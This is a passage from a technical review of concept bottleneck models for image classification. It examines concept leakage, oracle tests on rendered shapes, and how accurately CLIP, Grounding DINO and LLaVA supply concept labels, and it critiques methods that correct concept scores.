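*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests the whole concept layer in two ways. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so if the model still classifies well, its concept layer must carry other information. The second test replaces a model's concept predictions with the true values. This raised the accuracy of three designs but sharply lowered that of Label-Free CBM, which suggests that its final layer had relied on something other than the concepts'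 true values. The drop may be partly due to a change of scale, if the final layer was trained on graded scores and then received zeros and ones.

Researchers disagree about whether larger bottlenecks leak more. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal that leakage arises because the bottleneck is too small, which forces named units to carry extra information, and that adding unnamed units would reduce it. With random concepts, however, leakage grows with the number of units. Both can be true. When units are trained together with the class predictor, they can change to carry extra information the predictor uses, and training favors this more when there are few units. CLIP scores are fixed, so extra information gets through only when the final layer has many of them to combine.

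Leakage is also a different fault from a wrong name. Schmalwasser and colleagues found leakage in a model whose units detected their concepts without error, because the final layer used small differences in the scores that were unrelated to whether the concept was present. They note that a unit can also fail to detect its concept without leaking any information about the class.

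## Checking trained bottlenecks against known concepts

To check whether a bottleneck's units represent the concepts they are named after, researchers have to compare the units with what each image shows. Human labels of photographs are imperfect for this, since annotators sometimes mark features they can't see, such as tails. Computer-drawn images avoid this problem because a program that draws a red striped triangle can record its color, pattern and shape without error.

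Schmalwasser and colleagues ran this check in June 2026 on label-free bottlenecks that got their concept labels from three models. All three bottlenecks classified the images almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the final layer with the correct rule, accuracy dropped in all three, and in one it fell almost to chance.

### Shapes with recorded attributes

The images, called Elements, come from *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). In the simple version, each object has one of three colours (red, green or blue), one of four shapes (square, circle, triangle or plus) and one of three textures (spots, stripes or solid). That makes ten concepts and 36 combinations. Any colour can occur with any shape and texture, so a unit named "red" can't succeed by recognising a kind of object that is usually red, as it could with images of birds.

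Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small image network to identify objects in four-object pictures, then froze it. Each bottleneck sorted single-object pictures into the 36 combinations, using concept units that took the frozen network's features as input. Following the Label-Free CBM method, they trained one set of units to reproduce CLIP's scores and another to reproduce those of DINOv3, a 2025 image encoder that they paired with text. They trained a third set on yes-or-no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO. As a control, they trained units on the true labels after flipping 25% of them at random.

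### The oracle test

A learned final layer can make up for bad units, as it does for random concepts. The oracle test rules this out by keeping the trained units but replacing the final layer with the correct rule from concepts to classes. Under this rule, an image is a "red striped triangle" if it is red, striped and a triangle. If the units measure the concepts they are named after, accuracy should stay high.

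| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 in 36, or 0.03. The learned layer reaches at least 0.99 in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show which units are good. It also reached 1.00 when Schmalwasser and colleagues trained units on correct labels but very different pictures, such as abstract patterns, while the oracle scored 0.21.

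CLIP's accuracy of 0.54 is poor but far from worthless. If the oracle picks the highest-scoring colour, shape and texture, and all three are equally hard, CLIP's units get each one right about 81% of the time. For DINOv3, the figure is 92%.

### How 0.85 and 0.04 can both be right

Grounding DINO's units have the best concept accuracy of the three models but the worst oracle accuracy. Part of the explanation is that each object has only three of the ten concepts, so units that always output "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 0.70. Grounding DINO's 0.85 is only halfway between that and a perfect score.

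An accuracy of 0.85 means 1.5 wrong answers per image. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector struggles to find these concepts when they are present. If all of the units' errors were misses, they would find half of the three concepts that each image shows. The oracle needs all three. If the units found each one half the time, independently, and the oracle guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

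$$\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\Big)\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\Big)\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\Big) \approx 0.28$$

Absent concepts therefore explain why 0.85 looks better than it is, but not why a result is as low as 0.04. For a result that low, the errors must be concentrated in some kinds of concept. For example, units that always got colour and shape right but missed every texture would have a concept accuracy of 0.90. If a wrong texture also scored highest each time, the oracle would never be right.

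Another possible, less damning explanation is that some units score high on all images. The oracle compares scores across units, so it would choose such a unit too often even if the unit ranked the images perfectly. If it always chose the same colour, shape and texture for this reason, it would be right for 1 image in 36. Unlike a learned final layer, the fixed rule can't correct for these differences between units.

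Concept accuracy has the opposite weakness because it depends on where the cut-off between "present" and "absent" falls. CLIP's 0.56 is worse than always answering "absent", yet its units did fairly well under the oracle. In another run, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained units on correctly labelled pictures in which all four objects shared the concept. On single objects, these units had a concept accuracy of 0.70, the same as always answering "absent", but an oracle accuracy of 0.99. The cut-off was probably wrong for single objects, while the order of the scores was right. The area under the ROC curve, computed for each unit, would avoid both weaknesses, but the paper doesn't report it.

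### Random and systematic errors in the labels

In the control row, the units learned the concepts even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to how the units are trained. A concept unit is a weighted sum of image features, sometimes followed by a function that turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the unit's errors, measured against its training labels, are uncorrelated with every feature.

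Judged by the truth, a unit's error has two parts: the difference between the unit and its label, and the difference between the label and the truth. Training has already dealt with the first part. The unit is therefore also the best one for the true labels only if the second part is unrelated to the features:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde c_i-c_i)\,f_{ij}=0 \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

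Here $\tilde c_i$ is the label given to image $i$, $c_i$ is the true label, $f_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for that image, and $N$ is the number of images. Errors cancel in this sum if the labels are too high as often as they are too low for every kind of image.

Their example of a systematic error is a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose that of 100 images, 20 show a boat on water, 20 show empty water and 60 show neither. The model labels all 40 water images "boat", so 20 labels are wrong. The water feature is 1 for images with water and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for every wrongly labelled image, so the sum is 0.2 instead of 0. The unit that best fits these labels is a water detector, and training on more images of the same kind won't turn it into a boat detector.

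If 20 wrong labels are spread at random over 4 of the boat images and 16 of the others, images with boats get the label "boat" 80% of the time and images without boats get it 20% of the time, whether or not they show water. A unit that predicts these averages still scores every boat image above every other image. This happened in the control row, where the units matched their own faulty labels only 75% of the time but matched the true labels 98% of the time.

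Flipped labels don't strictly satisfy the formula either. A flip can only lower the label of an image with a boat and raise the label of one without, so the error is related to any feature that indicates boats. This moves the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2, which is harmless as long as the cut-off lies between them, so the formula is stricter than necessary. The harmful errors are those that make some boatless images look more like boats than other boatless images do.

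CLIP's mistakes on birds seem to be the damaging kind, because a unit trained to give every oriole a high score for "long tail" will learn to recognise orioles rather than long tails.

### A measure that ranks the models backwards

Schmalwasser and colleagues turned the formula into a measure of how systematic a model's errors are. They computed the correlation between the label error and the feature for each concept and each feature, then averaged the absolute values. The average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Lower is better, so they prefer Grounding DINO as the source of labels under this criterion.

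The oracle test ranks the three models in the reverse order. The differences in correlation are small, and correlation doesn't depend on how large the errors are, although their size also matters in the paper's own theory. It is also undefined for concepts that a model labels perfectly, as Grounding DINO did with "triangle" and "blue". The average correlation over all concepts can be high even when the labels for one group, such as textures, are useless, whereas the oracle fails if the labels for any one group do. Computing the correlation also requires the true labels, which could be used to test the units directly.

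There is a clearer problem with another of the paper's measures, the cosine between a unit's weights and those of a unit trained on the true labels. Units trained on randomly flipped labels were nearly always right, yet they scored 0.02, no better than units trained on labels from CLIP (0.05) or Grounding DINO (0.02). Different weights can evidently give the same answers, so a low cosine isn't evidence of a bad unit.

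### Labels from an object detector

The Grounding DINO bottleneck follows VLG-CBM, the design that Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2024 to make concept labels depend on what the image shows. It produces the labels in four steps:

1. Ask a language model for visual features of each class, as in Label-Free CBM.
2. For each training image, give Grounding DINO the list of features for that image's class.
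3. Keep the boxes it draws with a confidence above 0.15. A concept with a box counts as present, and every other concept counts as absent.
4. Delete concepts that never get a box in any image.

The last step should remove concepts that no picture can show, but it doesn't always work. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts that remained for birds.

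The second step matters more, because it makes the labels depend on the class. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not for gulls, the detector checks every crow for black wings, even a white one, but never checks a gull. So a gull with black wings is always labeled "absent". A unit trained on such labels can reduce its error by learning to tell crows from gulls.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's attribute labels. At a confidence cut-off of 0.15, the detector found 97% of the attributes that were present (its recall), and 72% of the attributes it reported were present (its precision), which they consider sufficiently high. But raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 99% to 87% and left precision between 71% and 72%. If the confidence reflected whether a feature was visible, a stricter cut-off should have removed a larger share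 of the false reports than of the true ones. A detector that reported nearly every feature listed for the species would produce figures like these.

In the Elements version, by contrast, the detector receives the whole list of concepts for every image, as Schmalwasser and colleagues describe it, so it gets no help from the class.

### Three designs on three datasets

In April 2025, Debole and colleagues tested LaBo, Label-Free CBM and VLG-CBM on three datasets of images with known or human-labelled concepts. Shapes3d contains rendered scenes with 42 concepts, such as the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the task is to detect whether a scene contains a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 attributes, such as eyeglasses and hair colour. CUB has 112 attributes. All designs used the same concept lists, taken from the human labels.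 Debole and colleagues also tested a fourth design, whose labels came from LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

They first compared the models' labels with the correct ones. The table gives precision and then recall.

| Source of the labels | Rendered scenes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
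| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures are probably generous, because Debole and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's output into yes or no.

Two of the models do best on birds and worst on plain coloured objects, which is odd because the birds' features are small and the vocabulary is specialised. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models may have met the bird descriptions in training, and that rendered scenes are unlike the images they learned from. A simpler explanation may be that both models were given class information. The question to LLaVA began by naming the image's class, and VLG-CBM's procedure gives Grounding DINO the class's concept list. Most of a bird's attributes can be inferred from its species, but the colour of a wall can't be inferred from whether the scene contains a red pill. CLIP's scores use no class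 information and show no comparable advantage on birds.

Debole and colleagues then trained the bottlenecks and scored their class predictions using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The next table shows this score first and concept quality second.

| Design | Rendered scenes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, human or known labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
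| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-Free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

The paper describes concept quality as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. This is almost certainly wrong, because an area of 0.25 would mean that the units tend to rank images without the concept above images with it. The figures look more like average precision, for which the chance level is the share of images that show the concept (about 0.12 on the rendered scenes). Comparisons within a column should still hold.

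Higher concept quality doesn't reliably come with higher class accuracy. On celebrities, all three label-free designs predict gender slightly better than the ordinary bottleneck, though their concept quality is about half as high. On birds, VLG-CBM has three times the concept quality of Label-Free CBM but a lower class score. According to Debole and colleagues, LaBo does badly on birds because it is the only design without an image network already trained on the same species. That network affected the class score more than concept quality did.

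The results on the rendered scenes call for some caution because the class depends on only two of the 42 concepts, "red object" and "pill shaped object", so Label-Free CBM could have good units for those two and bad ones for the rest. Its leakage suggests otherwise: on Debole and colleagues' measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Label-Free CBM scored 0.64 and LaBo 0.81, so their units for less relevant concepts carried a lot of information about red pills.

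On birds, leakage was 0.02 or less for all three designs, but this probably isn't reassuring. The measure counts only how much better the units predict the species than the true labels do. If the true labels are the same for every bird of a species, as in the usual 112-attribute version of CUB, they already identify the species very well, so units can carry plenty of class information without outperforming them.

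Two further measures gave much the same result as concept quality. Disentanglement is high if each unit predicts only one true concept, and impurity is high if units reveal more about one another's concepts than the true concepts reveal about each other. On birds, disentanglement was 0.75 for the ordinary bottleneck, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and below 0.20 for the two designs that use CLIP.

### Whether drawn shapes are a fair test

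CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mainly from photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's failures to the difference between photographs and geometric shapes on a white background. The objects are also small, 48 to 80 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide, so each covers at most a tenth of the picture. Some concept names are poor descriptions too, since few people would caption a plain red square "solid". A bottleneck for photographs could have better units than these.

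However, unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, CLIP named the colour and shape of single rendered objects correctly more than 90% of the time, so it doesn't generally fail on rendered objects. The celebrity pictures are ordinary photographs with everyday attributes, yet the best model's labels for them had a precision of only 0.69.

The shapes are too easy a test in one respect, because their colour, shape and texture vary freely. They can't reveal the most important error for birds, where a unit detects the species and outputs the features that species usually has. Schmalwasser and colleagues also looked for systematic errors on photographs, using 50 of CUB's attributes. The label errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the features of a network trained to recognise images, while random errors were not.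 Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human labels, which can also depend on the species.

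## Correcting the scores with labels or image regions

Researchers have tried to correct CLIP's concept scores by training on attribute labels or marked image regions. A successful correction is also evidence about what went wrong. If a small change makes the score for "red wings" follow the colour of the wings, the image encoder had already captured that colour, and the error lay in how its output was compared with the text. This reasoning fails if the change lets the model produce the right score another way, such as by identifying the species and relying on its usual wing colour.

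CLIP's usual image encoder, a vision transformer, divides a picture into small square patches and keeps a vector for each one. It produces a single vector for the whole picture only at the end, so details in the patch vectors may never reach the CLIP score or a repair that uses only the final vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that the final vector can't record which object has which attribute. Its proof assumes that changing an attribute shifts the vector only slightly, and in the same way for both objects. The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained is evidence against the paper's claim, at least for drawn scenes, because it recovered which attribute belonged to which object by changing only the text vectors. It also made the probes for images and the probes for text more alike.

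### A few labels per class

Selvaraj and colleagues, who had measured how poorly CLIP's scores match human labels, left CLIP unchanged and added a learned term to each score. The new score for concept $k$ is

$$s_k = x \cdot t_k + p \cdot w_k$$

where $x \cdot t_k$ is the CLIP score, $p$ is the average of the picture's patch vectors after rescaling, and $w_k$ is a list of 768 weights learned for that concept. The added term makes no use of the concept's text. With 312 bird attributes, it has about 240,000 weights.

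Training combines three losses:

- The concept loss compares the scores with human labels. It uses only a few labelled pictures per class: nine for CUB, eight for RIVAL and ten for AwA2.
- The class loss trains a linear classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.
- The contrastive loss makes the scores similar for pictures of the same class and different for pictures of different classes.

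Write $C_i$ for the list of all concept scores of picture $i$, and let $j$ be another picture of the same class. The contrastive loss for this pair is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(C_i,C_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(C_i,C_m)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine and the sum runs over the other pictures in the batch. The table shows the results in per cent.

| | CUB (birds) | RIVAL (everyday classes) | AwA2 (animals) |
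|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, CLIP | 24.43 | 58.85 | 49.02 |
| Concept accuracy, corrected | 63.53 | 77.48 | 81.13 |
| Class accuracy, CLIP | 75.84 | 95.63 | 90.14 |
| Class accuracy, corrected | 81.45 | 98.47 | 93.20 |

The correction also seems to stop CLIP from assigning a bird's main colour to all its parts. For one red bird, CLIP's eight highest-scoring concepts included "red wing", while the top eight after correction included "black wing".

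These gains are large, but the contrastive loss could produce much of them by training the model to recognise the class. In the earlier example of 100 orioles, 60 of them with visible tails, and 100 auklets, a model that predicts "long tail" for every oriole and no auklet is right for 80% of the pictures without using the tail. The contrastive loss encourages this because it penalises any difference between the scores of two orioles, even a correct one. The concept loss counteracts this only where pictures of the same class have different concept labels.

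AwA2 assigns attribute labels to whole classes, so every image in a class has the same labels. The corrected model recognised the class 93.2% of the time, so looking up the attributes of the predicted class would give a concept accuracy of at least 93.2%. The reported concept accuracy is lower, at 81.13%, so it is not evidence that the model learned to recognise the attributes in images. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, the eight highest corrected scores include "smelly", which is correct according to the labels.

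CUB has labels for individual pictures, so its result is better evidence, but it also shows signs of class learning. Selvaraj and colleagues report that the spread of scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, while the distance between species rose from 3.28 to 7.04. They count both changes as improvements, but photographs of the same species differ in which parts they show, so scores that measured visible attributes should vary too. Raw CLIP cosines vary by only about 0.02 within a species, so they must have rescaled the scores first, which makes the size of the fall uncertain.

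They also compared their method with training the last layers of CLIP's image encoder on the same labels. Class accuracy was similar, but their method had higher concept accuracy, especially when labels were scarce. This would be expected if the contrastive loss copies the labels of a few pictures to the rest of the class. The added layer could also explain it, since the two methods differ in both the loss and the layer.

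On white blood cells, the correction used half of the attribute labels and raised the accuracy of PLIP, the pathology model, from 42.56% to 64.19%, almost as high as that of a predictor trained directly on the labels. The image encoder therefore held information that was not reflected in the similarity scores. But the correction needed many more labels here than on the other datasets, and recovering the information this way amounts to training an attribute predictor.

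Selvaraj and colleagues didn't compare pictures of the same class with and without a concept. They acknowledge that a concept predictor can be right for the wrong reason, by relying on something other than the relevant part of the picture, and leave this for later study.

### Separating a concept from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues did make that comparison. Their correction, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), splits the CLIP score into one part related to the concept and another related to its surroundings, without retraining CLIP.

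The division is possible because the image vector is a sum. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from the patches, and each head adds a contribution from every patch to the final vector. The cosine with a text can therefore be split by head and patch, apart from a remainder from other components. For the text "long tail", every head has a map of how much each patch adds to the score.

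CHILI learns which heads to trust from pictures with masks that mark where a concept is. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training picture, choose a concept that it shows and take the mask for that concept.
2. Smooth each head's map to remove isolated spikes, which tend to hold information about the whole picture rather than about one place.
3. Mark the patches where the smoothed map is above its own average, and compute their overlap with the mask (the area they share divided by the area they cover together).
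4. Give the head a weight of $1-e^{-\alpha\,\text{overlap}}$, averaged over the training pictures, where $\alpha$ is a constant.

The weight is 0 for a head that never overlaps with the masks and approaches 1 as overlap grows, if $\alpha$ is large. Write $A_{h,i}$ for the smoothed contribution of head $h$ at patch $i$. The part of the score that CHILI keeps is

$$S_{\text{object}} = \sum_h w_h \sum_i A_{h,i}$$

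The inner sum covers every patch, including those that don't show the concept, so although CHILI keeps the heads that usually respond at the right place, it doesn't restrict them to that place in a new image. If an oriole's tail isn't visible, a head that usually responds to tails still contributes whatever it detects in the rest of the bird. Each head also has the same weight for every concept, even though a head that locates wheels well may not locate handles well.

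The table shows the within-class area under the ROC curve (chance is 0.5) and the percentage accuracy of concept bottlenecks built from each of the two kinds of score.

| | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area within the class, whole CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Area within the class, object part only | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Class accuracy, whole CLIP score | 74.67 | 73.55 | 65.05 |
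| Class accuracy, object part only | 74.34 | 72.80 | 64.90 |

Class recognition can't explain the improvement, because every comparison is between pictures of the same class. The heads contain some information about the concepts that the full score obscures. But the corrected score is still a poor detector. A picture with the concept scores higher than one without it only 60% of the time on ImageNet and 53% of the time on the bird dataset. An earlier method, locate-then-correct, did equally well on birds (53.2%) and somewhat worse on the other two datasets.

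The bird result is also the least certain, because boxes from Grounding DINO served both as masks for learning the weights and as test labels. Kazmierczak and colleagues add that their method ignores how earlier layers influence later ones.

The correction lowered class accuracy by at most 0.75 points, and by only 0.15 on birds. The researchers take the bird result as a sign that the bottleneck relied mostly on object-related signals. However, a bottleneck's final layer can classify well even from scores for random words, so it could probably recover most of the species information from the reduced scores too. The small loss in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the remaining scores reflect the concepts they name.

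### Training each concept on its own region

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained concept scores directly on marked image regions. Their evidence-aligned bottleneck, EA-CBM, scores every patch for every concept, then averages across patches to get each concept's score. Like the term Selvaraj and colleagues added, these scores come from learned weights and use no text. Yan, Feng and colleagues also retrained the last block of CLIP's image encoder.

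Besides the usual losses for concepts and classes, EA-CBM has three losses that use the regions. The matching loss trains the weights for "tail" to fit the patches on the tail better than the weights for other concepts do. The grounding loss raises the patch scores inside the region and lowers them outside. The perturbation loss trains the concept score to fall more when the region is blurred than when another part of the same object is blurred.

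Their main measure of localisation is the Concept Trustworthiness Score. For each test picture in which a concept is present and visible, they compute a heat map of where the score comes from and place a window 90 pixels wide around its highest point, in a picture 224 pixels wide. The window counts as a hit if it touches the marked region or, for birds, contains the point that marks the part.

On birds, EA-CBM scored 98.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best of the 12 other bottlenecks and 22.4% for VLG-CBM, which takes its labels from an object detector. The comparison favors EA-CBM because its heat map is essentially the map that the grounding loss trains.

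The window is also generous, as it covers 16% of the picture. For a region 45 pixels wide, a randomly placed window could touch it up to

$$\frac{(90+45)^2}{224^2} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. For a single point, the figure is 16%.

The most informative results come from removing some of the losses, and the next table gives them for birds, as percentages. The last column shows how often a concept's score fell more when the researchers replaced its region with the picture's average colour than when they covered other parts of the same bird. This would happen about half the time for a score that didn't depend on the region.

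| Region losses used | Class accuracy | Average precision of concepts | Localisation | Larger fall when the region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 32.8 | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| Matching and grounding | 86.1 | 32.1 | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| Perturbation | 86.5 | 32.9 | 23.5 | 95.2 |
| All three | 85.9 | 32.0 | 98.4 | 96.1 |

Class accuracy and concept precision barely change from row to row, so neither shows whether the score comes from the right part of the bird. Without the region losses, localisation is close to that of random windows, even though the model trained on the same concept labels.

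The second and third rows also show that localisation and dependence differ. With matching and grounding, the heat map nearly always peaks at the right part, but covering that part affects the score no more than it did without any region losses. With the perturbation loss alone, the score depends on the region, but the heat map usually peaks elsewhere. Yan, Feng and colleagues suggest this is likely because the vector for one patch can carry information from other parts of the picture. For example, the vector for a patch on the tail may encode that the bird is an oriole.

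Neither measure tests the attribute itself. On CUB, the region for any wing colour is both wings, so a unit that responds to wings of every colour would pass as "black wings" on both measures. The average precision of about 32% suggests that this is a real problem. That is better than the roughly 10% expected from random order, but the units are still fairly poor at distinguishing attributes, even though they locate the right part almost every time. Mistakes in the human labels also lower the average precision, but they can't explain the contrast between the rows for localisation.

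The covering test comes closer to a within-class test than anything Selvaraj and colleagues did, because it compares the same bird with and without the part in view. It doesn't compare different pictures of a species, or birds with different wing colours.

With the encoder completely frozen, EA-CBM's localisation on birds was still 95.5%, so CLIP's original patch vectors contain enough information to find the parts. Average precision fell to 25.1%, but this was above the 18.2% of Label-Free CBM, whose units copy CLIP's scores. So some of the attribute information was available but unused, and some appeared only when the researchers retrained the encoder. EA-CBM can also find the parts with few masks, as localisation was 81.7% with masks on 200 training pictures, 5% of the total.

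### Pointing to a blue bird

A heat map can look convincing without any correction for regions. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, developed a method called EZPC that uses neither attribute labels nor masks in training. It starts with CLIP's text vectors for a list of concepts and adjusts them so that the concept scores reproduce CLIP's class predictions, while a second loss keeps each vector near its starting point. If $a_k$ is the adjusted vector of concept $k$, $x$ the image vector and $u$ the vector of the class name, the concept contributes

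$$(x \cdot a_k)(u \cdot a_k)$$

to the score of the class. The second factor compares only texts, as in the bottlenecks that match concepts with class names.

One test of whether the concepts correspond to places in the picture used heat maps for two phrases on photographs of a single species, the Indigo Bunting. The map for "a blue-gray body" had its highest point on the bird in 96.7% of the pictures, and the map for "a red face" did in 1.7%. These percentages fit 58 and 1 out of 60 pictures.

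The contrast shows that the map depends on the phrase, since a map that highlighted the bird for every text would score high for both phrases. But the mask outlines the whole bird, so highlighting a foot or the beak instead of the body would also count. The map for "a blue-gray body" could highlight the bird because CLIP detects the colour, or because it associates the phrase with Indigo Buntings. Both explanations predict a high score for this phrase and a low one for "a red face".

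Female Indigo Buntings are brown, so comparing them with males would be a better test. If the phrase "a blue-gray body" pointed to females as reliably as to males, the result would reflect the species, or simply the presence of a bird, rather than the colour. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report results for the sexes separately. Other useful controls would be "an indigo bunting", which should point to the bird without describing its colour, and "a yellow body", which names the same part with the wrong colour.

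One of their examples suggests that the scores reflect association with the species. In the explanation for a picture of an Indigo Bunting, "a loud, cuckoo-like call" contributed 0.023 to the prediction, slightly more than "a blue-gray body" at 0.020, even though a photograph can't show a call. They acknowledge that some concepts reflect the class rather than the picture, such as "a hammock" for a picture of the sea with no hammock in it.

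### Newer encoders and models that answer questions

Replacing CLIP with a later model is another possible correction, but the results depend on the data. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which uses concepts to explain the decisions of other classifiers, compared four encoders, each at its best setting. On photographs of celebrities, two newer models, SigLIP (0.633) and Perception Encoder (0.573), were ahead of CLIP (0.409) on the paper's measure $\rho$. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, CLIP (0.331) was slightly ahead of SigLIP (0.318), and Perception Encoder scored 0.245. These figures rank the encoders for one explanation method and aren't rates of correct detection.

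Higher class accuracy cannot replace such a comparison. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, EZPC reached about 88% with SigLIP and 82% with the largest CLIP model it used, but Ozdemir and colleagues ran the pointing test only with a CLIP model.

Some researchers instead change how the comparison works. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder with captions split into shorter pieces, such as "a red cube". *ABE-CLIP* adjusts the text vectors, moving each object's vector towards its own attribute and away from the attributes of other objects in the caption. Both approaches address how attributes are paired with objects, so they help less with a bare descriptor such as "long tail", which names only one object.

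The FG-OVD benchmark tests more directly how well models that find objects from a description recognise attributes. Its wrong captions describe the same object with one or more attributes replaced, so recognising the object isn't enough to reject them. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) ran several detectors on it and found that they handled colour and material better than pattern and transparency, and that they still had major difficulty with small differences between attributes. Because the benchmark changes the caption rather than the picture, a detector could still score better by choosing the attribute that an object usually has.

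Researchers can directly ask a model that answers questions about images whether a bird has a long tail, but the answer still depends on an image encoder. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) improved how the SigLIP 2 encoder handles fine detail and used the improved encoder in such a model. The model's score on HRBench, a test of fine-grained perception, rose from 43.5 to 48.3, so at least some of its errors had come from the original encoder. However, HRBench covers more than attributes.

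Debole and colleagues' comparison of concept labels is more relevant. In it, LLaVA was more precise than CLIP on celebrity photographs but less precise on rendered scenes. LLaVA is an early model of this kind, and the comparison covers whole datasets, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would tell an oriole with a visible tail from one without.
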